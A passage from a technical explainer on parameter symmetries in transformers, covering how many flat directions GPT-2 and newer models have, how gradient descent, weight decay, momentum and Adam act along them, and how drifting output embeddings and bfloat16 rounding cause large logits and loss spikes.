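| Reading side: multiples of 1/γ added to the rows | 5,376 | 64,512 |
| Means of the position embeddings | – | 1,024 |
| Common shift of the tied embeddings | – | 768 |
| Total | 12,290 | 149,272 |

The reading side has one direction for each output of the matrices that read the stream, which gives 3 × 768 for queries, keys and values and 3,072 for the MLP. The total number of directions is about 0.12 percent of GPT-2's 124.4 million parameters.

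Adding up the rows is correct only if the directions in the table are linearly independent. They are independent if every combination that leaves all parameters unchanged has only zero coefficients. In such a combination, the LayerNorm-bias directions have zero coefficients because only they change β, and the common embedding shift has a zero coefficient because only it changes the token embeddings. Of the remaining directions, only the position means change the position embeddings, only the reading-side directions change the reading weights, and only the writing-side directions change the writing weights, so their coefficients are zero too. The directions that are left change only biases. The key-bias directions are the only ones that change b_K, the value-bias directions are the only ones that change b_V, and each of the two writing biases in a layer has one direction left, along **1**.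 Every coefficient is therefore zero, and the directions are independent.

The table omits the β of GPT-2's 25th LayerNorm, which comes just before the output embedding matrix. Absorbing this β would require an output bias with one entry per token, and GPT-2 has none.

Of the 149,272 directions, 57,112 are the same at every point in parameter space. These are the key biases, the writing-side shifts, the position means and the embedding shift, and the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue along each of them everywhere. The other 92,160 directions depend on the values of other weights. For example, the change in b_O that offsets a change in b_V depends on W_O. These 92,160 directions are guaranteed to have zero eigenvalues only where the gradient is zero. All of these counts are for the model without dropout, because dropout breaks some of the symmetries during training.

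The count also leaves out symmetries that mix or multiply weights. In each head, one can multiply the queries by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix and undo this in the keys. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts D² such unidentified parameters per head, where D is the key dimension, and finds a similar set for the value and output matrices. GPT-2's 144 heads therefore have 2 × 64² × 144 = 1,179,648 of these directions, about eight times the translation count.

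*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) shows that, outside a negligible set of parameters, such mixing and the reordering of heads are the only symmetries of an attention layer without biases. A bias-free attention layer on its own therefore has no translation symmetry. The GPT-2 attention symmetries in the table come from the attention layer's biases, its softmax and the LayerNorms around it.

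### Which directions remain in recent models

Recent open-weight language models lack most of the GPT-2 directions. Models with RMSNorm, which include Llama 4 and Qwen3 according to *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), lack the writing-side and reading-side shifts. RMSNorm also has no β to shift, according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*. Position embeddings have changed too, from learned vectors in GPT-2 to rotations, as Raschka describes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*.

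The linear layers mostly no longer have biases either. Gröger and colleagues list the biases of the 18 models in their experiments, and 13 have none. These include models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, SmolLM2 and newer Qwen families. The other five are Qwen2.5 models, which have biases only for queries, keys and values. The 18 models were used to test an adaptation method and are not a representative sample. Several are differently tuned versions of the same pretrained model, and counting each pretrained model once gives 10 of 14 without biases.

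Having biases does not guarantee free directions. Qwen2.5 uses rotary positions, so its key biases affect attention, and it has no attention output bias that could absorb its value biases. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have many more biases, in the query, key, value and output layers as well as the MLPs, according to the programming tutorial *GPT-OSS Inference from Scratch*. But they also use rotary positions, so their key biases affect attention too. Each head has an attention sink, a trained extra term in the softmax denominator, which prevents the output bias from fully absorbing a value bias.

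Redundancy does not seem to be the main reason for dropping biases. Namazifar and colleagues mention models that omitted the biases of linear layers and LayerNorms because training was more stable without them. *ViT-5* (2026) reports a noticeable improvement from removing the query, key and value biases in an updated vision transformer. But *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) found that removing the biases from all linear layers worsened a Llama-style language model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, so the final design keeps them.

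These two results are consistent with the derivations above. Both models normalize their queries and keys, so the key biases are not redundant in the usual way, and *Open-sci-ref-0.02* also removed biases inside the MLP, which no neighbouring layer can replace. Even redundant biases can affect training, as the different slopes of b_V and b_O show. The *Open-sci-ref-0.02* design has both value and output biases, so it keeps one of GPT-2's symmetries, the exchange between b_V and b_O.

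A typical recent model uses RMSNorm, rotary positions and no biases. Of the free directions on the list, it can have only those of the output softmax, and only if its output embedding matrix is separate from its input embeddings. Adding the same vector to every row of the output matrix then leaves the softmax output unchanged, which gives d free directions. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, that is 4,096 directions, or about one for every two million parameters. If the embeddings are tied, which *Transformers Are Born Biased* calls common practice, none of the directions on the list remain.

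Mixture-of-experts models can have further free directions. They replace each MLP with many smaller ones, the experts, and a linear layer called a router gives each expert a score. The model uses only the experts with the highest scores and weights their outputs. If a softmax produces these weights, adding the same vector to every row of the router's matrix shifts all the scores equally, which changes neither the selection nor the weights. Each such router therefore has d free directions, plus one if it has a bias. If a separate sigmoid produces each expert's weight instead, the same shift generally changes the weights.

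Image models are more varied. *Bug or Feature²* reports that diffusion transformers, which generate images by removing noise step by step, use adaptive LayerNorm. This layer still subtracts the mean but computes its gain γ and bias from inputs such as the current step. The reading-side symmetry generally fails because γ varies between steps, so adding a multiple of one step's 1/γ to a reading row does not contribute a constant at every step. The writing-side symmetry still holds if blocks add their output directly to the stream. It fails if the model first multiplies each coordinate of that output by a different factor, because scaling **1** this way no longer gives a multiple of **1**.

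## Gradient descent and weight decay along the flat directions

Shifting a network's parameters along a free direction never changes its output. Plain gradient descent leaves their position along that direction at its initial value, while weight decay pulls them towards the point with the smallest norm. If the direction stays fixed during training, the speed of this pull is known in advance.

### What plain gradient descent conserves

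Let u be a fixed flat direction and let q = u·θ. If u has ones on some parameters and zeros elsewhere, q is the sum of those parameters. A gradient step subtracts ηg from θ, where η is the learning rate and g the gradient, so

qₖ₊₁ = qₖ − η u·g = qₖ,

because the gradient has no component along u. In the earlier two-class example, both biases were 1 and their slopes were −0.269 and 0.269. A step with learning rate 0.1 changes the biases to 1.0269 and 0.9731, and a step with learning rate 10 changes them to 3.69 and −1.69. Both pairs sum to 2.

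Step size does matter for multiplicative symmetries. When a later normalization layer cancels the scale of some weights, Kunin and colleagues show that the squared length of those weights stays constant only if the steps are infinitely small. With a finite learning rate η, it grows by η²|g|² per step, because a step at right angles to the weight vector leads away from the origin. Under a translation symmetry, the steps are at right angles to u, so they leave q unchanged whatever their length.

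Batch noise doesn't change q. Neither do learning-rate schedules or clipping of the whole gradient, which only multiply g by a number. Rescaling each coordinate separately, as Adam does, generally changes q. Tanaka and Kunin point out more generally that an optimizer based on a non-Euclidean measure of distance need not respect the symmetries of the loss.

A softmax layer has one conserved sum for each column of W and one for the biases. Kunin and colleagues count 201 for their version of the image classifier VGG-16, one per class plus one for the biases, but they should have counted one per input to the last layer instead of one per class. Their total of 18,067,464 parameters is consistent with a last layer with 1,024 inputs, which gives 1,025 conserved sums. GPT-2 without dropout would have 57,112 conserved quantities under plain gradient descent, one for each of its fixed directions. For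 its tied embeddings, the conserved vector is the sum of all token embeddings minus the sum of all position embeddings.

Directions that depend on other weights generally lack such a quantity. The value bias b_V and the output bias b_O of an attention layer are an example. Because the gradient for b_V is W_Oᵀ times the gradient for b_O, the combination

r = b_V − W_Oᵀb_O

stays constant as long as W_O does, which is the case in bias-only fine-tuning with plain gradient descent. When W_O also trains, r changes with it. This is the failure of "closedness" described earlier. Nguyen and Montúfar also give an example without any biases. A network that multiplies its input by two 2 × 2 matrices has four independent continuous symmetries but only three independent conserved quantities, and the symmetry that rotates the hidden coordinates adds none.

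### Exponential decay

Weight decay of strength λ changes the update to θ → (1 − ηλ)θ − ηg. Taking the dot product with u removes the gradient again, which leaves

qₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)qₖ, and so qₙ = (1 − ηλ)ⁿq₀ ≈ exp(−λt)q₀,

where t = ηn is the number of steps times the learning rate. Neither the data nor the loss appears in this formula.

The decay is often slow. If ηλ = 3 × 10⁻⁵ (for example, η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1), q falls by a factor of e in about 33,000 steps, and 5 percent of its initial value is left after 100,000 steps. If the learning rate instead falls linearly from 0.0003 to zero over those 100,000 steps, 22 percent is left, because the exponent is λ times the sum of the learning rates over all steps, and this schedule halves the sum. A model trained for only a few thousand steps at this rate keeps nearly all of its initial offset.

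Weight decay along a fixed flat direction u does not affect the function the network learns. If two networks start with parameters that differ by αu and train on the same batches, their gradients are equal, so after n steps their parameters differ by (1 − ηλ)ⁿαu. Weight decay shrinks this difference but keeps it along u, so the two networks compute the same function at every step.

Weight decay does give the total objective curvature along u. The penalty ½λ|θ|² adds λ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, and since Hu = 0,

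(H + λI)u = λu.

The Hessian of the total objective thus has an eigenvalue of exactly λ along u, even though the function does not change in that direction. The objective also has a unique minimum on each line along u, at q = 0. Newton's method would reach it in one full step, because it divides the slope along u, which comes only from the penalty, by this curvature. Under gradient descent, q decays towards zero exponentially.

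### Two tests of the decay law

Kunin and colleagues tested the formula on VGG-16 without batch normalization. They trained it on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 photographs in 200 classes, for 100 epochs (about 39,000 steps) with a batch size of 256 and a constant learning rate of 0.1. They recorded the column sums of the last layer's weights at four strengths of weight decay.

| Weight decay λ | Steps for a factor of e | Column sum left after 100 epochs |
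|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 100,000 | 68% |
| 0.0005 | 20,000 | 14% |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 2% |

The column sums did not start at zero. The experiments used Kaiming normal initialization, which in its usual form gives each weight a variance of 2/1,024, so the sum of 200 weights is typically about √(200 × 2/1,024) ≈ 0.63 in size. The measured sums then followed smooth exponentials that matched the predictions almost perfectly in the plots. The formula is an identity given the architecture and the update rule, so the experiment mainly confirms that it still holds despite rounding errors over a realistic training run. In the same experiments, the squared lengths of the convolutional weights could not be predicted in advance, because their formulas include the gradient norms accumulated during training.

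Miyagawa (2022), in *Toward Equation of Motion for Deep Neural Networks*, measured the decay more precisely. The network had three linear layers without biases and a softmax, and trained on all 60,000 MNIST digits at each step in 64-bit arithmetic. Miyagawa tracked the mean of all the last layer's weights, a combination of its column sums. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the measured decay rate was 0.00100050035 per step, compared with 0.001 from the law exp(−λt). Miyagawa's correction for the finite step size raises the prediction to ηλ + ½(ηλ)² = 0.0010005. The discrete recurrence gives the rate directly as −log(1 − ηλ) = 0.00100050033, and the correction is the second term in the series for this logarithm. The results were just as close for five other settings, with rates down to one millionth per step.

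### Momentum and the two kinds of weight decay

Momentum keeps a running velocity v and moves the parameters by it:

vₖ₊₁ = βvₖ − η(g + λθₖ) and θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + vₖ₊₁.

Here β is a number such as 0.9 that sets how much of the old velocity survives each step. Because the decay term λθ enters through the velocity, like the gradient, this is coupled weight decay. The component of vₖ along u is qₖ − qₖ₋₁, and the gradient has none, so

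qₖ₊₁ = (1 + β − ηλ)qₖ − βqₖ₋₁.

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives this recurrence and solves it exactly. The solutions are combinations of powers ρᵏ, where ρ is a root of ρ² − (1 + β − ηλ)ρ + β = 0. Without weight decay, the roots are 1 and β, and q stays constant if the velocity starts at zero. With weak decay, the larger root is about 1 − ηλ/(1 − β), so momentum of 0.9 makes the decay about ten times faster, and the 33,000 steps in the example become about 3,300. Momentum also speeds up learning in the other directions by a similar factor, because it accumulates gradients there in the same way.

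If ηλ is greater than (1 − √β)², the roots are complex and q oscillates around zero. Kunin and colleagues observed this in VGG-16 with a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.005, so ηλ = 0.0005. Kim's formula gives the following values for these settings.

| Momentum β | Oscillates if ηλ exceeds | Behaviour at ηλ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Falls by a factor of e in 2,000 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.0026 | Falls by a factor of e in about 190 steps |
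| 0.99 | 0.000025 | Oscillates with a period of about 288 steps |

With β = 0.99, a column sum that starts at 1 passes through zero and reaches about −0.49 after about 144 steps. The swings shrink by a factor of e every 199 steps, so the extra momentum no longer makes the sum decay faster. In the experiment, the sums oscillated only at β = 0.99, consistent with the predictions in the table.

Kunin and colleagues explain the oscillation with a continuous approximation,

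½η(1 + β)q″ + (1 − β)q′ + λq = 0,

which is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. Weight decay is the spring, and 1 − β is the friction. Strong momentum leaves so little friction that the weight overshoots its resting point. The loss does not appear in this equation, so the swings have no effect on the loss and don't indicate unstable training.

Decoupled weight decay shrinks the parameters directly and leaves the decay out of the velocity:

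vₖ₊₁ = βvₖ − ηg and θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + vₖ₊₁ − ηλθₖ.

With decoupled decay, if the velocity along u starts at zero, it stays at zero, and q shrinks by the factor 1 − ηλ per step whatever the momentum. At the usual small values of ηλ, q does not oscillate. Kim compared coupled and decoupled decay in a linear model with η = 0.05, λ = 0.002 and β = 0.95. The measured decay rates were 0.00208 and 0.00010 per step, respectively, so shrinking by a factor of e took about 480 steps with coupled decay and 10,000 with decoupled decay. Kim warns that conventions differ between training codes. For example, if a library does not multiply the decoupled decay by the learning rate, the rate per step is λ instead of ηλ.

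### Null directions that do affect test error

Kim studies grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and generalizes only much later. The theory covers linear models trained with squared loss on all the data at once. In these models, the recurrence applies to every direction that leaves the predictions on the training examples unchanged, a much larger set than the symmetries. Many of these directions change the predictions on new examples, so as weight decay slowly shrinks the parameters along them, the test error can improve long after the training error has stopped changing.

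In one of Kim's experiments, a small nonlinear network with 6,528 parameters learned to add numbers modulo 17 from 158 examples. It fitted all of them after about 400 steps, but took about 10,500 steps to reach 90 percent accuracy on the remaining examples. At step 2,000, the network had 3,842 independent parameter directions that left its training predictions unchanged to first order. At least 2,040 of them changed its predictions on 120 unseen examples. A true symmetry direction doesn't change predictions on any input, so weight decay along it cannot contribute to grokking.

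For exact symmetries, the recurrence also holds under much weaker conditions than in Kim's theory. It requires only u·g = 0, which is true for a fixed symmetry direction with any loss that has the symmetry, any batch and any nonlinear network. The all-ones direction of a softmax layer stays the same throughout training, but directions that depend on the training data are less stable. In the modular addition network, Kim tracked the directions that were null at step 2,000 and affected unseen examples. The component along them decayed several times more slowly than the theory predicts, which Kim attributes to the null directions rotating as the network learned new features.

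### The representative with the smallest norm

For softmax weights, the pull towards q = 0 leads to the centred representative. Adding v to all n rows wᵢ of W changes their total squared length to Σᵢ|wᵢ + v|². This is smallest when Σᵢ(wᵢ + v) = 0, so v must be minus the mean row w̄. The saving is n|w̄|², because

Σᵢ|wᵢ|² = Σᵢ|wᵢ − w̄|² + n|w̄|².

The earlier three-class layer with rows (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, −1) has total squared length 7. Subtracting the mean row, (1, 0), from each row reduces this to 4. Using class 3 as the reference, which means subtracting its row instead, gives 10. Minimizing the squared length of the output biases in the same way makes them sum to zero.

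Weight decay subtracts the mean of each column because it penalizes squared weights. A penalty on absolute values would subtract the median instead. For example, the squared penalty turns the column (0, 0, 3) into (−1, −1, 2), while the absolute penalty leaves it unchanged.

Centred class vectors also appear in the theory of neural collapse, a regular pattern that classifiers can approach late in training. In its simplest form, with equally common classes, the class vectors have equal lengths, equal angles between them and a sum of zero. The zero sum does not depend on the special assumptions behind the rest of the pattern. Wherever the gradient of the penalized loss is zero, the gradient of the unpenalized loss with respect to W equals −λW. Each column of that gradient sums to zero, so each column of W does too, however unbalanced the classes are.

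The penalty is symmetric across classes only if the layer keeps the redundant row. If we remove the redundancy by fixing one class's weights at zero and then apply weight decay to the others, the penalty depends on which class we choose as the reference. For the three-class layer, the penalty is 10 with class 1 or class 3 as the reference but only 4 with class 2. The classifier that minimizes the total objective also depends on this arbitrary choice.

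For the value and output biases, the network's output depends only on their combined constant c = W_Ob_V + b_O. To find the pair with the smallest |b_V|² + |b_O|² for a given c, substitute b_O = c − W_Ob_V and set the derivative in b_V to zero:

b_V − W_Oᵀ(c − W_Ob_V) = 0.

The solution is

b_O = (I + W_OW_Oᵀ)⁻¹c and b_V = W_Oᵀb_O.

The pair of biases with the smallest total squared length makes r, the combination defined above, equal to zero. In one dimension, with W_O = 3 and c = 10, that pair is b_V = 3 and b_O = 1, with a total squared length of 10. Putting the whole constant into b_O would give a total of 100, and putting it into b_V would give 11.1. If W_O is 0.5 instead, the pair is b_V = 4 and b_O = 8, so the larger share goes to the output bias.

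In this case, the redundancy can influence the function that the network learns. With W_O = 3, a constant that has a penalty of 100 in a model with only an output bias has a penalty of 10 in a model with both biases, so weight decay discourages large constants less when both are present. The penalty also falls as W_O grows. Neither effect occurs for the softmax shift, because its direction doesn't depend on any other weight.

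### When biases and gains are exempt

Training recipes commonly apply weight decay only to weight matrices and exempt the biases and the parameters of normalization layers. A general condition shows what this does to the redundant parameters. At a point where the gradient of the total objective vanishes, ∇L + λDθ = 0, where D is a diagonal matrix with a one for each parameter that decays and a zero for each exempt one. Taking the dot product with a flat direction u(θ), which may depend on other weights, removes ∇L and leaves

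u(θ)·Dθ = 0.

If the direction changes only parameters exempt from weight decay, this condition imposes no constraint, and weight decay does not select among the equivalent parameter settings. The table applies the condition to some of GPT-2's redundancies and to an untied output layer with biases. The table assumes gradient descent, not Adam.

| Parameters | Everything decays | Biases and normalization parameters exempt |
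|---|---|---|
| Rows of an untied output matrix | Sum to zero | Sum to zero |
| Output biases before the softmax | Sum to zero | Keep their initial sum |
| Key biases | Zero | Keep their initial values |
| Value and output biases of attention | b_V = W_Oᵀb_O | Depend on the course of training |
| Columns of a writing matrix | Sum to zero | Sum to zero |
| Tied token and position embeddings | Equal sums | Equal sums, if both decay |

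If the biases exempt from weight decay start at zero, their conserved sum stays zero, so they are already centred. Starting the value and output biases at zero gives the pair with the smallest norm only if W_O stays fixed. Otherwise, the split between them depends on how W_O changed during training.

Some directions combine exempt and decaying parameters. The reading-side shifts of a LayerNorm, for example, change a row of weights and its bias together. If the bias is exempt, weight decay shortens the row as much as possible and moves the constant into the bias at no cost. In the earlier example, 1/γ was proportional to (2, 2, 1, 6), whose dot product with the layer's output is always 14. Suppose the row is (1, 2, 0, 1) and its bias is zero. Holding γ and β fixed, the representatives with the smallest penalty are:

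| Parameters that decay | Row of weights | Bias | Penalized squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | (1, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | – |
| Weights and bias | (0.90, 1.90, −0.05, 0.70) | 0.70 | 5.40 |
| Weights only | (0.47, 1.47, −0.27, −0.60) | 3.73 | 2.80 |

For any input, all three rows give the same output. But the last entry of the row of weights changes from 1 to −0.60, only because the recipe exempts the bias from weight decay.

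## Adam, drifting output embeddings and large logits

Plain gradient descent conserves the sum of the output embeddings (the rows of the last weight matrix), and weight decay shrinks that sum at a known rate. Most language models are trained with Adam, which breaks this conservation law by giving every parameter its own step size, so the mean output embedding drifts. If the output embeddings are separate from the input embeddings, the drift has no effect on predictions in exact arithmetic. On real hardware, however, it can make the logits so large that rounding destroys the differences between them.

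### A three-token example

For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the slope and a running average v of the squared slope, called the second moment. Its update is

θ → θ − η m/(√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small number, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. Here m and v include Adam's correction for starting at zero, so on the first step m is the slope itself and √v is its absolute value.

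In the earlier example with logits (2, 1, 0), hidden vector (1, 2) and class 2 correct, the slopes in the first column of W were (0.665, −0.755, 0.090). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step changes that column as follows:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.665 | −0.755 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Change under gradient descent | −0.0665 | 0.0755 | −0.0090 | 0 |
| Change under Adam | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

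Adam divides each slope by its own size, so all three changes have the same size and no longer cancel. The slopes in the second column are twice as large, but Adam makes the same changes there. The mean output embedding therefore moves by −0.033 in both coordinates.

On later steps, the running averages m still sum to zero over the tokens, because each list of slopes does. The quotients m/√v generally don't, unless all tokens have the same second moment. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) makes this argument and shows that the second moments differ widely. Measurements during the training of several models showed that a token's second moment is roughly proportional to how often the token occurs in the data, with an average R² of 0.85 for a linear fit. If one token is 100 times rarer than another, its second moment is about 100 times smaller, so Adam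 takes a step about ten times larger for the same slope.

The loss gradient for token i's embedding is (pᵢ − yᵢ)h, so each update moves the correct token's embedding towards h and all the others away from it. Under gradient descent, these movements sum to zero. Adam magnifies the movements of rare tokens, which mostly move away from h because they are seldom the correct token. This explains why the drift can keep one direction for many steps. The drift alone doesn't determine the sign of the mean logit, because the hidden vectors also change during training.

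### Sharing the second moment

Coupled Adam, which Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk propose, replaces the second moments of the embeddings by their average over all tokens, separately for each hidden coordinate. All tokens then have the same divisor, so the updates from the output layer sum to zero again. For a GPT-2-style model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the averages over three runs were:

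| Measure | Adam | Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the mean embedding, relative to the average length | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Word-similarity score | 5 | 57 |
| Test loss | 3.03 | 2.97 |
| Average accuracy on seven language tasks | 0.346 | 0.350 |

The word-similarity score is 100 times the correlation between human ratings of word pairs and the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Cosine similarity depends on the mean embedding.

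The lower loss does not show that centring helps, because Coupled Adam also removes the larger steps for rare tokens. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk made a second comparison that helps to separate the two effects. They trained the embeddings with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which also keeps the output-layer updates at zero sum, and tuned its learning rate. The test losses of the 125-million-parameter model were:

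| Training tokens | Adam | Coupled Adam | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 3.14 | 3.12 | 3.17 |
| 10 billion | 3.07 | 3.03 | 3.07 |
| 20 billion | 3.03 | 2.97 | 3.00 |

Coupled Adam and SGD both kept the relative length of the mean embedding at 0.03 or less, yet their losses differed by 0.03 to 0.05. With 5 billion tokens, SGD did worse than ordinary Adam, whose mean embedding had a relative length of 0.67. So the step sizes affect the loss, whether or not the mean does.

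The gain was also much smaller or absent in larger models. In models with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on roughly compute-optimal amounts of data, Coupled Adam raised the loss by about 0.015. With four times as much data, it lowered the loss by 0.001 to 0.002. These results come from one run per setting.

In these larger models the mean drifted somewhat even under Coupled Adam, reaching a relative length of 0.14 in the longest run. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect this happens because the input and output share one matrix. The symmetry argument supports this explanation, since in models with rotary positions, sharing the matrix removes the flat direction. The total gradients, which include the input's contribution, then need not sum to zero.

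### Why an invisible shift can hurt

The mean logit is the dot product μ·h of the mean output embedding μ and the hidden vector. If μ grows and h has a component along it, all the logits move away from zero together. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, illustrate the danger with an example from earlier work by Zoph and colleagues. One logit is 128.5 and ten others are 128. The first token's probability is

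1/(1 + 10e⁻⁰·⁵) ≈ 0.142.

Suppose one logit is 128.5 and ten others are 128. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 128 and 256 are 1 apart, so 128.5 rounds to 128. All eleven logits are then equal, and the probability of the first falls to 1/11 ≈ 0.091. Subtracting the maximum inside the softmax can't restore the lost difference. If every logit were 128 lower, the values would be 0.5 and 0, which bfloat16 represents exactly.

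The embeddings lose precision in the same way. In common mixed-precision training, the software keeps 32-bit weights but converts them to bfloat16 before each matrix multiplication. If a coordinate is 0.01 in one embedding and 0.02 in another, the two values stay distinct in bfloat16. If the mean embedding has moved by 8 in that coordinate, the values become 8.01 and 8.02, and both round to 8, because bfloat16 numbers just above 8 are about 0.06 apart.

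### Remedies for large logits

Trainers have several ways to keep logits small, and only some of them preserve the symmetry of the model and the loss.

The z-loss adds λ(log Z)² to the loss, where Z is the sum of exponentials in the softmax denominator and λ is usually 10⁻⁴. Adding c to every logit adds c to log Z, so this penalty breaks the symmetry of the loss. For the logits (2, 1, 0), log Z is 2.41 and the penalty is 0.0006. For (102, 101, 100), log Z is 102.41 and the penalty is 1.05.

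The z-loss is smallest when log Z = 0, which makes each logit equal to the logarithm of its token's probability. The mean logit is then at most −log V for a vocabulary of V tokens, or −10.8 for V = 50,304. This fits the negative mean logits that Stollenwerk and colleagues observed with z-loss. Changing the last layer can shift all the logits together only by an amount of the form v·h + c, which generally can't make log Z zero for every input. The z-loss therefore affects the probabilities somewhat, as well as setting the overall level of the logits.

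Soft-capping, which Google's Gemma 2 models use with a default cap of 30, breaks the symmetry of the model itself, as shown earlier. Unlike the other remedies, which act only during training, it remains part of the model afterward.

Stollenwerk and colleagues propose two alternatives that act directly on the mean output embedding μ. The first, μ-loss, adds λ|μ|² to the training loss, again with λ = 10⁻⁴. The cross-entropy keeps its translation symmetry, so among equivalent output matrices the penalty is smallest for the centred one, as it is with weight decay. Unlike weight decay, μ-loss does not penalise differences between embeddings.

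The μ-loss adds only 2λμ/V to the gradient of each embedding, about 4 × 10⁻⁹ times μ for V = 50,304. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, it would shrink μ by less than one part in a billion per step. Adam multiplies this contribution by about 22,000 if the second moment is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, the average that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk estimate for their own models. But the multiplier differs between tokens, so the μ-loss can also change the differences between embeddings. Stollenwerk and colleagues report that it slightly changes the standard deviation of the logits.

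The second alternative, μ-centring, subtracts μ from every output embedding after each optimizer step. In an untied model, this moves the embeddings exactly along the flat direction, so it only chooses one of many equivalent sets of embeddings. It has no hyperparameter to tune.

Ordinary weight decay also pulls the mean towards zero, but Adam keeps moving it away. If Adam moves the mean by a constant amount D per step and weight decay removes 10⁻⁴ of the mean per step, the mean levels off at 10,000 D. In a run of 100,000 steps, that is a tenth of the drift without weight decay, which may still be too much.

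Stollenwerk and colleagues compared these methods in models of 16 to 221 million parameters, each trained on 13.1 billion tokens at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. For each method they computed the learning-rate sensitivity. This is how far the final loss lies above the best loss, averaged over the seven learning rates, with the loss at initialization as an upper limit for failed runs. The results for 221 million parameters and separate input and output embeddings were:

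| Method | What happens to the common shift | Learning-rate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays free | 0.412 |
| Weight decay | Shrinks along with all the weights | 0.253 |
| z-loss | Changes the training loss | 0.109 |
| Soft-capping | Changes the model's probabilities | 0.073 |
| μ-loss | Changes the training loss through the mean embedding | 0.056 |
| μ-centring | Returns to zero after every step | 0.061 |

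The ranking of the methods varies with model size. At 57 million parameters, z-loss (0.235) did worse than weight decay (0.102), and at 29 million, soft-capping had the lowest sensitivity. Divergence depends partly on chance, so Stollenwerk and colleagues treat soft-capping, μ-loss and μ-centring as equally good and rank the other methods below them. Tied embeddings gave similar results.

### How can centring change the outcome?

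The result for μ-centring is puzzling. As shown earlier, moving the parameters along a fixed flat direction doesn't change the loss's gradient, so Adam's running averages stay the same. In exact arithmetic, an untied model trained with μ-centring would therefore compute the same function at every step as one trained without it. Yet the sensitivity fell from 0.412 to 0.061, and by at least a factor of six at all five model sizes.

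Rounding is the obvious candidate, and Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) tested it in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*. They studied models whose loss falls normally for most of training, then rises and never recovers. For the main test, they trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the compute-optimal amount, and varied the precision of only the output layer. They used separate input and output embeddings and no weight decay. The table gives the number of failures in five runs, with a dash where they report no result.

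| Precision of the output layer | Rate 0.003 | Rate 0.01 | Rate 0.03 | Rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit throughout | – | – | – | 0 |
| 32-bit weights, bfloat16 multiplication | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| bfloat16 throughout | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The logits grew in the 32-bit runs too, but without causing a failure, which is good evidence that the failures required rounding error as well as growth. At regular intervals, Chen and colleagues recomputed the logits in 32-bit arithmetic from the same hidden vectors and compared them with the bfloat16 logits. The difference grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. Relative to the spread of the logits, it increased with the ratio of the mean logit to that spread, as expected if a shift common to all the logits leaves fewer digits to represent the differences between them.

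They then tested μ-centring, z-loss and a third method, which trains the output layer with SGD with momentum and the rest of the model with Adam. All three kept the rounding error small and prevented the failures at a learning rate of 0.1. The methods act on different parts of training (the embeddings, the loss and the optimizer), so they plausibly help because they all limit rounding error. The comparison doesn't prove this, because z-loss and SGD also change how the model learns.

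Keeping the mean at zero does not prevent every instability. Chen and colleagues also ran experiments without the trained gains in the normalization layers, which made sudden loss spikes more common. At a learning rate of 0.21, a 162-million-parameter model failed with both plain Adam and μ-centring, though its final loss was lower with centring (4.09 against 12.55). With SGD on the output layer, the same model remained stable up to 0.3, the highest learning rate they tried.

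SGD on the output layer did well only with a momentum of 0.99. At a learning rate of 0.1, the same model reached a loss of 3.683 with a momentum of 0.99 and 3.926 with the more usual 0.9. The loss with Adam was 3.642. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may explain why SGD did slightly worse than Coupled Adam in the earlier comparison, which used a momentum of 0.9.

### Rounding inside the loss

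Rounding can also break the zero sum before the Adam update. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the example of logits (9, −9, −9) with the first token correct. The exact slopes are about (−3.0, 1.5, 1.5) × 10⁻⁸. Standard software computes the first as 1/(1 + 3.0 × 10⁻⁸) − 1. In 32-bit arithmetic the denominator rounds to 1, so the result is zero, but the other two slopes stay positive. The slopes now sum to 3.0 × 10⁻⁸, so even plain gradient descent will move the mean output embedding.

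This happens once the correct logit exceeds the log-sum-exp of the other logits by about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, or about 5.5 in bfloat16. Barron and colleagues fix it by computing the correct token's slope as minus the sum of the other tokens' slopes.

*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how such tiny sums can matter in long training without weight decay. When the correct token's slope rounds to zero, the remaining slopes push the mean output embedding away from the mean hidden vector, and then push the hidden vectors away from the mean output embedding. Each push strengthens the other, and under the paper's assumptions both means grow exponentially. Eventually some examples lose their large margin, and their slopes return suddenly. By then Adam's second moments have become very small, so it takes an enormous step and the loss spikes.

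Two interventions support this account. Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed the spikes, and so did subtracting the mean from each example's logit slopes so that they again sum to zero. Without these changes, spikes occurred in all 20 runs with four image classifiers on CIFAR-10. A fifth architecture, ResNet18, had none, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its faster learning.

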